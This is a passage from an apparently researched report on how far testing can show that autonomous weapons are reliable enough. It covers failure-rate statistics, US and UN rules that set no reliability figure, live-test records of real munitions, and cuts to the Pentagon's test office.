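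It also suggests that an autonomous system able to target enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminate than a marked minefield or artillery fire. This may be right, but the unit matters again. An anti-tank mine attacks any heavy vehicle that drives over it, so its q is 1. If markings keep civilians out so well that only one mine in 1,000 ever meets a civilian lorry, each mine has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful attack. The munition with a q of one in a million has the same chance, because it flies around and assesses 1,000 objects. Better discrimination per object doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes if the weapon also meets many more objects.

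In *Balancing the lopsided debate*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja complain that the UN expert group's reports describe the risks in detail but barely mention possible benefits such as greater accuracy. They also grant that the benefits are uncertain. The fair way to settle the matter would be to measure both error rates.

### The human error rate

If an army knew that its soldiers attacked the wrong thing in a fraction h of engagements, it could show that a munition does better by running about 3/h trials without a failure. For a human rate of 1%, that is an affordable 299 trials. But h is hard to measure. RAND could compare driverless cars with people because American authorities count road deaths and estimate the miles that people drive. In combat, the people who misidentify a target may also be the ones who record what it was, and it is hard to see who would count the times a soldier looked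 at a civilian lorry and correctly held fire.

Estimating h would also take more data than testing the munition. As in the RAND calculation, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. If human crews err in 1% of engagements, analysts would need reliable accounts of about 9,600 engagements, roughly 32 times the number of failure-free trials required for the munition.

The available numbers from the 2003 war are too limited to compare the automatic system's error rate with people's. Besides the two Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board describes a US pilot who fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. These two errors by the automatic system and one by a person don't give comparable rates, because the Board examined only incidents that involved Patriot and had no count of how often pilots correctly recognised a friendly battery.

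One published figure from a more recent war is much worse than 1%. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Mako and Al-Thani, 2026) cites a reported error rate of 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of people to target in Gaza. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike. The figure describes names on a list, not engagements, and it measures software and hurried human review together. A 10% limit would be very easy to meet, since only 29 failure-free trials would show that a munition errs in fewer than 10% of engagements. A munition just under that limit would make nearly 1,000 wrongful engagements in the campaign of 10,000.

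Even a reliable comparison of average failure rates would not show how much the number of failures varies. Two crews may judge the same confusing scene differently, but two copies of the same program generally will not. Munitions running the same program could therefore match human crews on average but, unlike the crews, risk making the same mistake a thousand times in a week.

AI developers entered this argument in 2026. That February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) explained why his company, Anthropic, would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Without proper oversight, he added, the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement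 that professional troops show every day. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), and Emil Michael, the under-secretary quoted in that headline, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military. Mako and Al-Thani write that the agreement OpenAI then reached with the Pentagon referred to existing policy on human control.

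Amodei gave no actual or acceptable failure rate, so his judgement cannot be compared with any row of the table above. It also concerned general-purpose models, whereas drones such as the Shrike run dedicated computer-vision software. His judgement is still notable because a developer with a commercial interest in praising its product declined to vouch for it in this use.

### Targets for which no rate is enough

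Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, separates whether machines can target people lawfully from whether they should. Testing can help answer only the first question. Three million trials without a failure would not persuade someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person.

Human Rights Watch argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because of how they make life-and-death decisions, even when the machine picks the right person. In Human Rights Watch's 2026 statement to the UN talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Bonnie Docherty asked states to extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people, though she accepted that this could wait for treaty negotiations.

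The ICRC wants the same ban, partly because of the risk of error. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The claim about combat is in effect a prediction that p will stay too high for human targets. Good enough evidence could in principle overturn that prediction, but not the dignity argument, which does not depend on p.

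The ICRC would restrict the objects that autonomous weapons may target to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon, and a munition that recognised it perfectly would still be attacking civilians. The restriction removes this source of wrongful engagements, which better recognition could not fix, but a munition can still mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher. The ICRC therefore also wants the weapons it would allow to be adequately reliable and tested in realistic and variable conditions.

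## Do the rules on autonomous weapons set a reliability figure?

The rules on autonomous weapons set no maximum failure rate, and the ICRC's phrase "adequately reliable" is about as precise as they get. American and British policies call for testing without giving a figure, and diplomats at the UN have argued for years over words such as "predictable" without setting one. Testers therefore have to look elsewhere for the failure rate they need to judge whether 300 failure-free trials are enough.

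### The American directive

The US Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current text dates from January 2023. Developers must rigorously verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software, which means checking that the system meets its specification and that the specification suits the job. They must also test the weapon realistically during development and under operational conditions.

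The directive's aim is a weapon that will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control. The directive's term "unintended engagement" covers more than wrongful engagement because it includes unacceptable harm to bystanders.

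The words about adaptive adversaries are the most demanding part, because an enemy who learns can raise p. Suppose the hypothetical munition attacks the wrong thing in 0.01% of ordinary engagements, but in 20% of those where the enemy uses a certain decoy. If the enemy uses the decoy in one engagement in 100, p is about 0.2%. If the enemy notices that the decoy works and uses it half the time, p rises to about 10%. Testers therefore need people to play an inventive enemy, and even a failure-free record against them is weak evidence of how the munition would perform against a more inventive one.

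The directive's definition of failure lists causes such as jamming, decoys, coding errors and cyber attacks, each of which testers can turn into a trial condition. It also lists unanticipated situations on the battlefield, which nobody can write into a test plan.

"Minimize" sets no limit on p, and readers have to assume some unstated balance with military usefulness. Even as a demand for improvement, it is hard to check. If engineers add a second classifier that halves p from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of passing 300 trials without a failure rises only from 74% to 86%, so a clean record is weak evidence that the classifier helped.

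The directive comes closest to a statistical requirement in the duties it gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official who oversees major weapons tests independently of the programmes being tested. The director judges whether testing provides "sufficient confidence" that developers have minimized these failures. The directive does not specify a confidence percentage or a limit on the failure probability p. Showing that p is at most 1% takes 69 failure-free trials at 50% confidence and 459 at 99% confidence.

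If developers change the system after its initial operational testing, they have to check it again. This includes regression testing, which reruns earlier tests to see whether the change has broken something that used to work. The directive gives no number of trials for this either. How far the earlier test results still count as evidence for the changed system is a separate statistical question.

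Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as those protecting ships and bases from missile salvos. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The approving officials could demand a failure rate for a particular weapon, but the directive does not require them to.

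The directive may soon change. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president's June 2026 order on military AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026). Until it does, the 2023 text applies. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters for testing because it determines which weapons need the two approvals.

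### "Predictable" and "reliable" at the UN

The UN expert group spent three years on a draft known as the rolling text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it repeatedly, and the two words appeared in some versions but not others.

| Date | Text | "Predictable" and "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Earlier drafts | Present |
| 18 December 2025 | Revised rolling text | Absent |
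| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report, paragraph 39(c) | Present, with the qualifier "adequately" |
| 11 August 2026 | Chair's suggestions, paragraph 40(c) | Present, without "adequately" |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | Absent |

The August version asked states to ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and said that their functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable. Delegations debated this wording in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records their reasons.

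Pakistan's delegate explained most clearly what the terms were for. Commanders have to judge before an attack whether it will be lawful, which they can do only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability let investigators work out afterwards who was responsible.

Predictability and reliability in this sense are different from a low failure probability. A munition that attacks every white van it sees is both predictable and consistent. A munition with a p of 1% is unpredictable in any single engagement, but if its errors are independent, an army can predict about 100 wrongful engagements in 10,000.

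Turkey objected to the removal of "adequately". Without it, the Turkish delegation argued, the sentence could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. No failure-free test can show that the failure probability p is zero, which supports Turkey's argument. France, Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. But "adequately" would remove the impossible requirement without setting a level of reliability, and none of these delegations proposed a figure.

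Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. To avoid intruding on national decisions, China wanted to delete all three terms, but not "reliable". Israel feared that requiring predictable effects would suggest a degree of certainty that the law of war does not require, but it could accept "sufficiently predictable and reliable". India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". The UK said that afternoon, according to a separate United Nations transcript, that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning.

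The United States argued that the law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. Under the wording it proposed instead, states would test the weapons to "assess the reliability" with which they identify, select and engage targets, but the weapons would not have to reach any set level of reliability.

All four terms were removed on the final day. IANS, relaying a *Washington Post* report, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors and removed the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government responded to its questions. Austria later gave a partly matching account at a public meeting. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting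 Parties*, its delegate said that paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which the delegate did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

At the same meeting, the chair said the adopted report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement gives a test team a reason to test the weapons but doesn't set a standard for passing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down".

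The deletion affects testers less than it may seem, because the deleted words never came with a number. It mainly affects future negotiators, who would have to get the word "reliability" restored before they could add a figure for it to the text. Ireland had argued that the important thing was to mention the concepts so that successors could carry them forward.

According to a United Nations transcript from the first day of that week, South Africa's delegate proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "positively identify" a target, in order to add certainty and reliability. Read literally, this definition might have excluded a weapon that often misidentified its targets, leaving it outside the rules.

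### "Realistic simulations"

States also disagreed about how to test. Earlier drafts called for "realistic simulations", but in August the chair dropped "realistic" because delegations could not agree on what it meant. He said the group had adjusted the testing language over time to keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds.

The Irish delegate replied that purely virtual simulations would not give reasonable certainty about how a system performs in changing situations, and wanted the word "realistic" restored. Mexico said that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Brazil also preferred to keep "realistic", but warned against wording that might let states test these weapons in actual operations. The UK thought simulations might not always be necessary if developers could establish performance in another way.

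The ICRC suggested a compromise, under which simulations would be representative of the expected operational environment "to the extent feasible". Representativeness matters because the rule of three assumes that trials are drawn from the operational profile. However, "to the extent feasible" would excuse a state that could not meet this condition. Even if nobody could have built a better simulation, the simulation gap would remain and the rule's assumption would not hold.

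Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, also objected to the legal status of these measures. In March, it asked states to delete a phrase that presented the measures as additional to legal obligations, because it wanted them to become the basis of binding rules.

### The November mandate

The adopted report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works. Early in the week, most states there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. One draft that night still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Those words were then removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for Lex International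 and plainly favours a treaty, but he quotes the successive drafts.

The experts will keep drafting rules on autonomous weapons until 2028, and whether the rules will be legally binding won't be decided until they make a recommendation, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts work by consensus, so any one state can block a reliability figure, including either of the two that reportedly struck out the word "reliable".

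### Landmines have a figure

The same convention has set limits on failure rates before. During the September debate, Ireland pointed out that Amended Protocol II, the convention's 1996 rules on mines and booby traps, contains engineering parameters that go beyond the general law of war. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol's technical annex requires designs in which no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

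A test team can work with this because the annex specifies the failure, the unit and the limit, and leaves out only the confidence level. At 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 mines with none still working after 120 days, a large but feasible trial on a fenced field. They can also see whether each mine has failed without staging encounters with civilians.

Such a rule is harder to write for an autonomous weapon. Because its p varies with the setting, a single figure would be too strict for a weapon used at sea or too loose for one used near towns, and manufacturers could choose the unit that made their weapon look most reliable. These are good reasons not to copy the mine rule directly, but they don't justify having no figure. Negotiators could instead require each state to set a limit for each weapon and specify the unit, the confidence level and the conditions it covers. States might still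 choose very different limits, but a tester could fail a weapon that didn't meet its limit.

Getting states to publish the figures would also be difficult. The draft rules on legal review only encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, while protecting national security and commercial secrets. When the group finished its work, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

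### Legal review and British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons and determine whether their use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The United States and Turkey are among the states outside the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons anyway.

A lawyer can use test results in the review. She might approve the invented munition for open desert and refuse it for a road with village traffic. The law prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. A munition that picks the wrong target half the time would probably fail that test, and one that errs once in a million engagements would pass, but no treaty sets a maximum value of p between those two rates.

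In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation to the UN talks said that, as good practice, reviewers should use realistic testing to understand a weapon's likely effects in different operational contexts. They should also review an existing weapon again when armed forces plan to use it in a significantly different way. Legal reviewers therefore depend on testers for evidence, but the testers may be waiting for the reviewers to tell them how much evidence is enough.

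Software updates raise the same difficulty. Under the September draft, a modification needed a new review if it had a "substantial impact" on how the weapon finds and engages targets. New Zealand pointed out that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. The UK preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal review. Neither word specifies how large a rise in p would require a new review.

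British policy also sets no reliability figure. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), gives instructions for applying five ethical principles to military AI, including reliability. Systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and must perform within acceptable parameters, which officials are to review as systems change or move to new settings. "Demonstrably" is a stronger term than most in this field, since it rules out relying on the manufacturer's assurance. But each project decides its own acceptable parameters, so the strength of the demonstration depends on who sets them.

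### What testers can do with "adequately reliable"

A test plan needs five decisions. The American directive, the most detailed of these texts on testing, settles some of them only in part.

| Decision | What the directive provides | What the test team still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Unintended engagements and loss of control | Whether to count wrongful engagements separately |
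| Test conditions | Realistic, with an adaptive enemy | The mix of weather, traffic and enemy tactics |
| Limit on failure probability | "Minimize" | The figure and its unit |
| Confidence | "Sufficient" | The percentage |
| Testing after a change | Required | The number of new trials |

The choices in the middle rows can determine whether a weapon is approved. Suppose two teams examine the invented munition's 300 failure-free engagements, and both have instructions to approve it only if it is adequately reliable. The first takes this to mean a failure probability below 1% per engagement, with 95% confidence, and approves the munition. The instructions also allow the second team to require an average of fewer than one wrongful engagement over the planned campaign. Showing that takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, so the munition has completed 1% of the trials it needs.

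The second team could defend its stricter limit by citing the consequences of a failure, which the directive also requires developers to minimize. The first could reply that the army needs the munition this year and that the alternative is artillery. Further trials can't settle this disagreement, which is about how many wrongful attacks are acceptable and for what military gain. Unless someone with authority over the programme decides that beforehand, the team will probably run the trials it can afford and call the result adequate.

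## What reliability do military test programmes actually demonstrate?

A missile programme can usually afford a few dozen live shots. That is enough to show that a weapon works about eight or nine times in ten, which is roughly what armed forces require of an ordinary munition. The US Air Force, for example, required its JASSM cruise missile to work 80% of the time. In nearly all these tests, though, a person chose the target, so the results are little evidence of how often a weapon that chose its own targets would attack the wrong ones.

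### The buyer's risk and the seller's risk

Before a reliability demonstration test, the buyer and the seller agree on a rule for passing it. They base the rule on two reliability values, one low enough that the buyer wants to reject the equipment and a higher one that the seller believes the equipment has reached. The buyer's risk is the chance that equipment at the low value passes the test. The seller's risk is the chance that equipment at the high value fails it. The Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production* (MIL-HDBK-781A) calls these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

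The handbook measures reliability in average hours between failures, which suits equipment that runs continuously. One of its standard plans lasts 4.3 times the low value, an average that the test is meant to reject, and ends in rejection at the third failure. If the low value is 100 hours, the test lasts 430 hours and allows two failures. Equipment that fails every 100 hours on average would pass about 20% of the time, and equipment that fails every 300 hours on average would be rejected about 17% of the time. Testers may not accept the equipment early, even after 400 hours without a failure, because these probabilities apply only to the full test.

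A munition flies once, so testers count shots instead of hours. Suppose the buyer wants 90% reliability with 80% confidence. A munition that works exactly 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, chance of succeeding in all 16 shots. That is below the 20% that 80% confidence allows, so 16 successes without a failure are enough. Fifteen would fall just short, at 20.6%. At the 95% confidence used so far, the same 16 successes show a reliability of only 83%.

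The buyer can also allow some failures and ask for more shots:

| Failures allowed | Shots | Chance that a 90% reliable munition passes | Chance that a 95% reliable munition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 19% | 56% |
| 1 | 29 | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 42 | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 54 | 20% | 28% |

The buyer has about the same protection in every row, and the extra shots mainly benefit the seller. With 16 shots, a munition that fails 5% of the time, half the rate the requirement allows, is more likely to fail the test than to pass it. A manufacturer with a good weapon and a small test budget therefore has reason to resist a strict plan.

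A sequential test plan can save time by letting testers stop as soon as the results are clear enough either way. According to a British defence manual on the Safety and Reliability Society's website, such a test can run longer than a fixed one but will on average finish sooner if the equipment is as good as the seller hopes. However, if the requirement is a failure rate of one in a million, even a sequential test with a 20% risk of error on each side could not accept a munition until it had completed well over a million trials without a failure.

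### Tracking a weapon while engineers fix it

A demonstration test applies to a finished design. During development, engineers find and correct faults, so a simple average over all the trials would count failures that can no longer happen. Reliability growth models are meant to estimate the weapon's current reliability.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study that the Pentagon commissioned, traces these models to J. T. Duane, who observed in 1964 how complex aircraft accessories improved during development. Larry Crow later gave Duane's pattern a statistical form at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, or AMSAA. In the resulting Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time t is

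N(t) = λtᵝ

and the failure rate at time t is λβtᵝ⁻¹. The scale λ and the exponent β come from the test data. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. If it is 1, the rate is constant and the model reduces to the Poisson process used earlier for driverless cars.

Suppose a seeker fails five times in a 1,000-hour test, at hours 10, 40, 100, 250 and 600, and engineers correct each fault as it appears. The estimate of β is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(1,000/tᵢ), where tᵢ is the time of the i-th failure. The sum is 12.0, so β is about 0.42. The estimated failure rate at the end of the test is β × 5/1,000, or one failure every 480 hours, compared with an average of one every 200 hours over the whole test.

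The seeker has run for only 400 hours since the last fix. By the rule of three, those hours alone support a limit of at most one failure per 133 hours at 95% confidence. The model's more favourable figure also depends on the assumption that reliability has improved smoothly along the curve, which requires the fixes to work and the test conditions to stay the same.

The Pentagon's handbook on the method, *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C), offers it as guidance, not as a requirement. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (2013), from a Pentagon technical information centre, warns that if the timing or quality of fixes makes the curve fit badly, testers should not use it to assess the latest version or to predict future reliability. The National Research Council adds that military tests do not always keep conditions constant. For weapons that fly only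 once, ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, an engineering reference page, recommends the model only when reliability is high and there are many trials.

If testing produces no wrongful engagements, the growth model cannot be fitted to them, because there are no failure times and the formula for β becomes zero divided by zero. When there are failures, the failure rate falls slowly as testing continues. In the seeker example, halving it again would take more than three times as much testing, which is one reason growth models cannot reach ultra-high reliability.

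### How often US weapons miss their requirements

Military systems often miss even ordinary reliability requirements. The National Research Council found that half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full-rate production. Directive 3000.09 relies on the same official's judgement of "sufficient confidence".

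The study gives several other counts, which are hard to compare because they cover different systems and years. Of 170 systems that DOT&E had overseen since 1985, 30% had not demonstrated their required reliability. Among the largest programmes, 41% of operational tests met the requirement between 1985 and 1990, but 20% did between 1996 and 2000. In fiscal year 2011, 9 of 15 systems fell short. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told the study panel that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms abolished many military standards and cut the staff who oversaw engineering and testing.

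Some of the systems that missed their thresholds may have been reliable enough but failed by chance, since small tests often reject good equipment, as the table of test plans shows. But the panel traced most of the shortfalls in operational tests to poor reliability early in development, and argued that the Pentagon had relied too much on testing and too little on design to make systems reliable.

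The production decisions matter more for judging test evidence. A demonstration plan that limits the buyer's risk to 20% offers no protection if the buyer puts a weapon into service unchanged after it fails the test. The panel also notes that the government commits to large purchases before reliability problems become evident, so it bears most of the risk that a commercial manufacturer would bear through lost sales and warranty costs.

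DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. The office judged 3 of 13 systems operationally suitable, a category that covers reliability along with availability, safety and training. In the previous nine years it had judged 77 of 159 suitable. If the underlying rate had not changed, a result that poor would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

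### Live shots of real weapons

The StormBreaker, or Small Diameter Bomb II, is a 250-pound glide bomb that can hit moving vehicles in bad weather using radar, an infrared camera and a laser sensor. It is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because aircrew or ground controllers supply the targeting data, but its seeker has to find and recognise a vehicle by itself. According to DOT&E's *SDB II*, Air Force F-15Es released 59 of the bombs in operational tests between June 2018 and May 2019. DOT&E counted 45 successes and 9 failures, and left 5 "no tests" out of the score.

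Nine failures in 54 shots rule out a failure rate above about 27% at 95% confidence. An official scoring board had counted 11 failures, but DOT&E excluded two because a ground controller's equipment, which was not in service, had sent the bombs faulty guidance. Including those two raises the upper limit to about 30%.

Three of the nine failures came from problems with the algorithms or the seeker, the parts most relevant to choosing the right object. DOT&E reported that in 15 of 19 earlier guided flight tests, the bomb engaged its target and correctly told wheeled from tracked vehicles. One bomb hit the secondary target, and three tests had failures. If the hit on the secondary target counts as a wrongful engagement, one in 19 tests is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%. Whether the hit should count depends on what the crew intended, which the score does not record.

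During the same operational tests, the programme also flew the seeker on aircraft without releasing a bomb. It made more than 2,260 passes at targets and logged 483 hours of seeker operation without a failure. That result is consistent with the three algorithm or seeker failures in 54 releases if the hours measure only whether the seeker kept running. A manufacturer that quoted only these flights would make the bomb look far more dependable than the live releases did.

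JASSM, a stealthy cruise missile, flies a route that people plan in advance. DOT&E's *Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)* reports that 6 of 10 missiles from one production lot succeeded, well short of the 80% requirement. The Pentagon then demanded a 16-shot acceptance test before signing the contract for a later lot. After further modifications, 15 of 17 launches succeeded. One missile did not detonate, and another never left its B-1 bomber because of a fault in the aircraft.

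DOT&E did not count the aircraft's fault against the missile, which gives 15 successes in 16, an observed success rate of 94%. At 80% confidence, this result demonstrates a reliability of at least 82%, just above the requirement, and at 95% confidence it demonstrates at least 74%.

The GBU-57, the largest American bunker-buster, has not failed in its few combat uses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the 14 bombs dropped on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 guided accurately and functioned as intended, and that DOT&E then took the weapon off its oversight list.

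| Weapon | Shots counted | Failures | Highest failure rate still possible, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StormBreaker, operational test | 54 | 9 | 27% |
| JASSM, earlier lot | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| JASSM, later lot | 16 | 1 | 26% |
| GBU-57, combat use | 14 | 0 | 19% |

None of these records rules out a failure rate of one in ten, although engineers can also draw on component tests, simulations and their understanding of the design. The hypothetical manufacturer's 300 live engagements would be more than five times the number in StormBreaker's operational test.

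Testing can be much slower than the ten live engagements a day assumed earlier. StormBreaker's operational test averaged about five releases a month. At that rate, 300 engagements would take five years and three million would take 50,000 years. Progress can be slower still. According to DOT&E, the Navy completed two of its four remaining live operational tests of the bomb on F/A-18 fighters in fiscal year 2024.

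### Bomblets on the range and in the field

Cluster munitions allow a more direct comparison between test results and combat. Each shell or rocket scatters dozens or hundreds of submunitions that either explode or become duds, so a modest number of shells provides thousands of trials. After a war, clearance teams can count the duds on the ground.

The best-known case is the M85, an Israeli bomblet designed to self-destruct if its main fuze fails. Armies that tested it put its dud rate at around 1% or 2%. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), a study for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strikes in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in 2006. They found that about 10% of the bomblets had failed.

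Chance cannot explain a gap that large between the test and field dud rates. If the true dud rate on the test range had been 10%, a sample of 1,000 bomblets would have contained about 100 duds, and the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be negligible. Field rates are also uncertain, because analysts must estimate how many bomblets an army fired at each site, and an underestimate inflates the dud rate. But the field rates would have to be too high by a factor of five or more to explain the gap. More likely, the bomblets worked better on the range than in the field, where soft soil, trees and slopes can keep a bomblet from striking hard enough, or at the right angle, to set off its fuze.

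If the invented munition's p were likewise ten times higher in the field, the 1% limit from its 300 failure-free engagements would become 10%. This gap would also be harder to discover than one in dud rates, because duds stay on the ground where people can find them, whereas investigators can recognise a wrongful engagement only if they know what the weapon's users meant it to attack.

### Combining developmental and operational tests

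Developmental tests, which help engineers improve a design, usually supply more data than operational tests, in which ordinary military users try the weapon under realistic conditions. Discarding the developmental data is wasteful. The DOT&E annual report endorses statistical methods that combine data from separate test events, and calls for evaluators to use results from contractors' tests through to early service.

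Bayesian methods provide a way to do this. The evaluator starts with a flat prior, updates it with the developmental results and uses the outcome as the prior for the operational test. If the two sets of trials are equally relevant, this amounts to adding up the counts. Otherwise the evaluator multiplies the developmental counts by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. With f failures in n developmental trials and g failures in m operational ones, the estimated chance that the next shot fails is

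(1 + w × f + g) / (2 + w × n + m)

Pooling earlier shots with operational test results can mislead, and the StormBreaker bomb is an example. DOT&E had recorded 40 successes and 13 failures before operational testing. If an evaluator ignores those shots (w = 0), the estimated failure probability after the operational test is 18%, with a 95% upper limit of 27%. If she counts them in full (w = 1), the estimate rises to 21% and the limit to 28%. She has doubled the number of shots but learned nothing useful about the current bomb, because many of the added failures came from versions that engineers have since changed.

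When there are no failures, the weight given to developmental trials matters more, and in the other direction. Suppose the hypothetical munition completes 300 developmental engagements and then 60 operational ones, all without a failure. The upper limit on p is about 5% if the evaluator ignores the developmental trials, 1.4% if she counts each as half a trial and 0.8% if she counts them in full. She cannot determine the right weight from the records alone, because it depends on how closely the developmental range resembled the battlefield and how much the software has changed.

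More elaborate models estimate how similar the data sets are instead of fixing a weight by hand. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues (2015) applied such models, both Bayesian and conventional, to developmental and operational tests of the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles whose variants share many parts. Sharing information works well for the Stryker because every variant breaks down often enough to provide data. For a munition with no failures in either kind of test, the similarity of the two records shows little, since failure probabilities of 0.1% and one in a million would usually both produce clean results. However an evaluator combines the tests, the combined record cannot count for more trials than were run.

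### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

Choosing such weights, and judging whether a test was realistic enough, takes experienced staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut work he considered redundant, which he estimated would save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

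That article summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Staff who assess weapons told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. There were gaps in expertise in areas such as electronic warfare, which matters for autonomous weapons because jamming can make every copy of the same software fail together. DOT&E also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Breaking Defense dates the list of 173 to May 2025, but the office's annual report gives the same total for 30 September, so it is unclear how many programmes remain.

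GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee weapons. When work stopped on a support contract, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also worried that the armed forces might use the middle tier, a faster acquisition route, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. According to POGO, a watchdog group, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July 2026. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law. Most of the shot counts above come from those reports.

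The cuts came as the Pentagon was writing more guidance on testing autonomy. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the office issued in December, sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in September, covers the earlier stages of testing. Both documents need staff who can apply them. According to the annual report, the office plans to study where the workforce now lacks expertise, and measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems will require specialists in software integration and data analysis.

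In its annual report, DOT&E asks the Pentagon to invest in a credible "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, where real hardware and software can run against simulated surroundings under realistic conditions. It also wants test ranges to have safe areas, radio spectrum and instruments for trials of several unmanned systems at once. DOT&E accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but it insists that testers check simulations against physical results. In fiscal year 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes had not provided enough resources to validate their models.

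## Why did software engineers conclude that testing cannot show ultra-high reliability?

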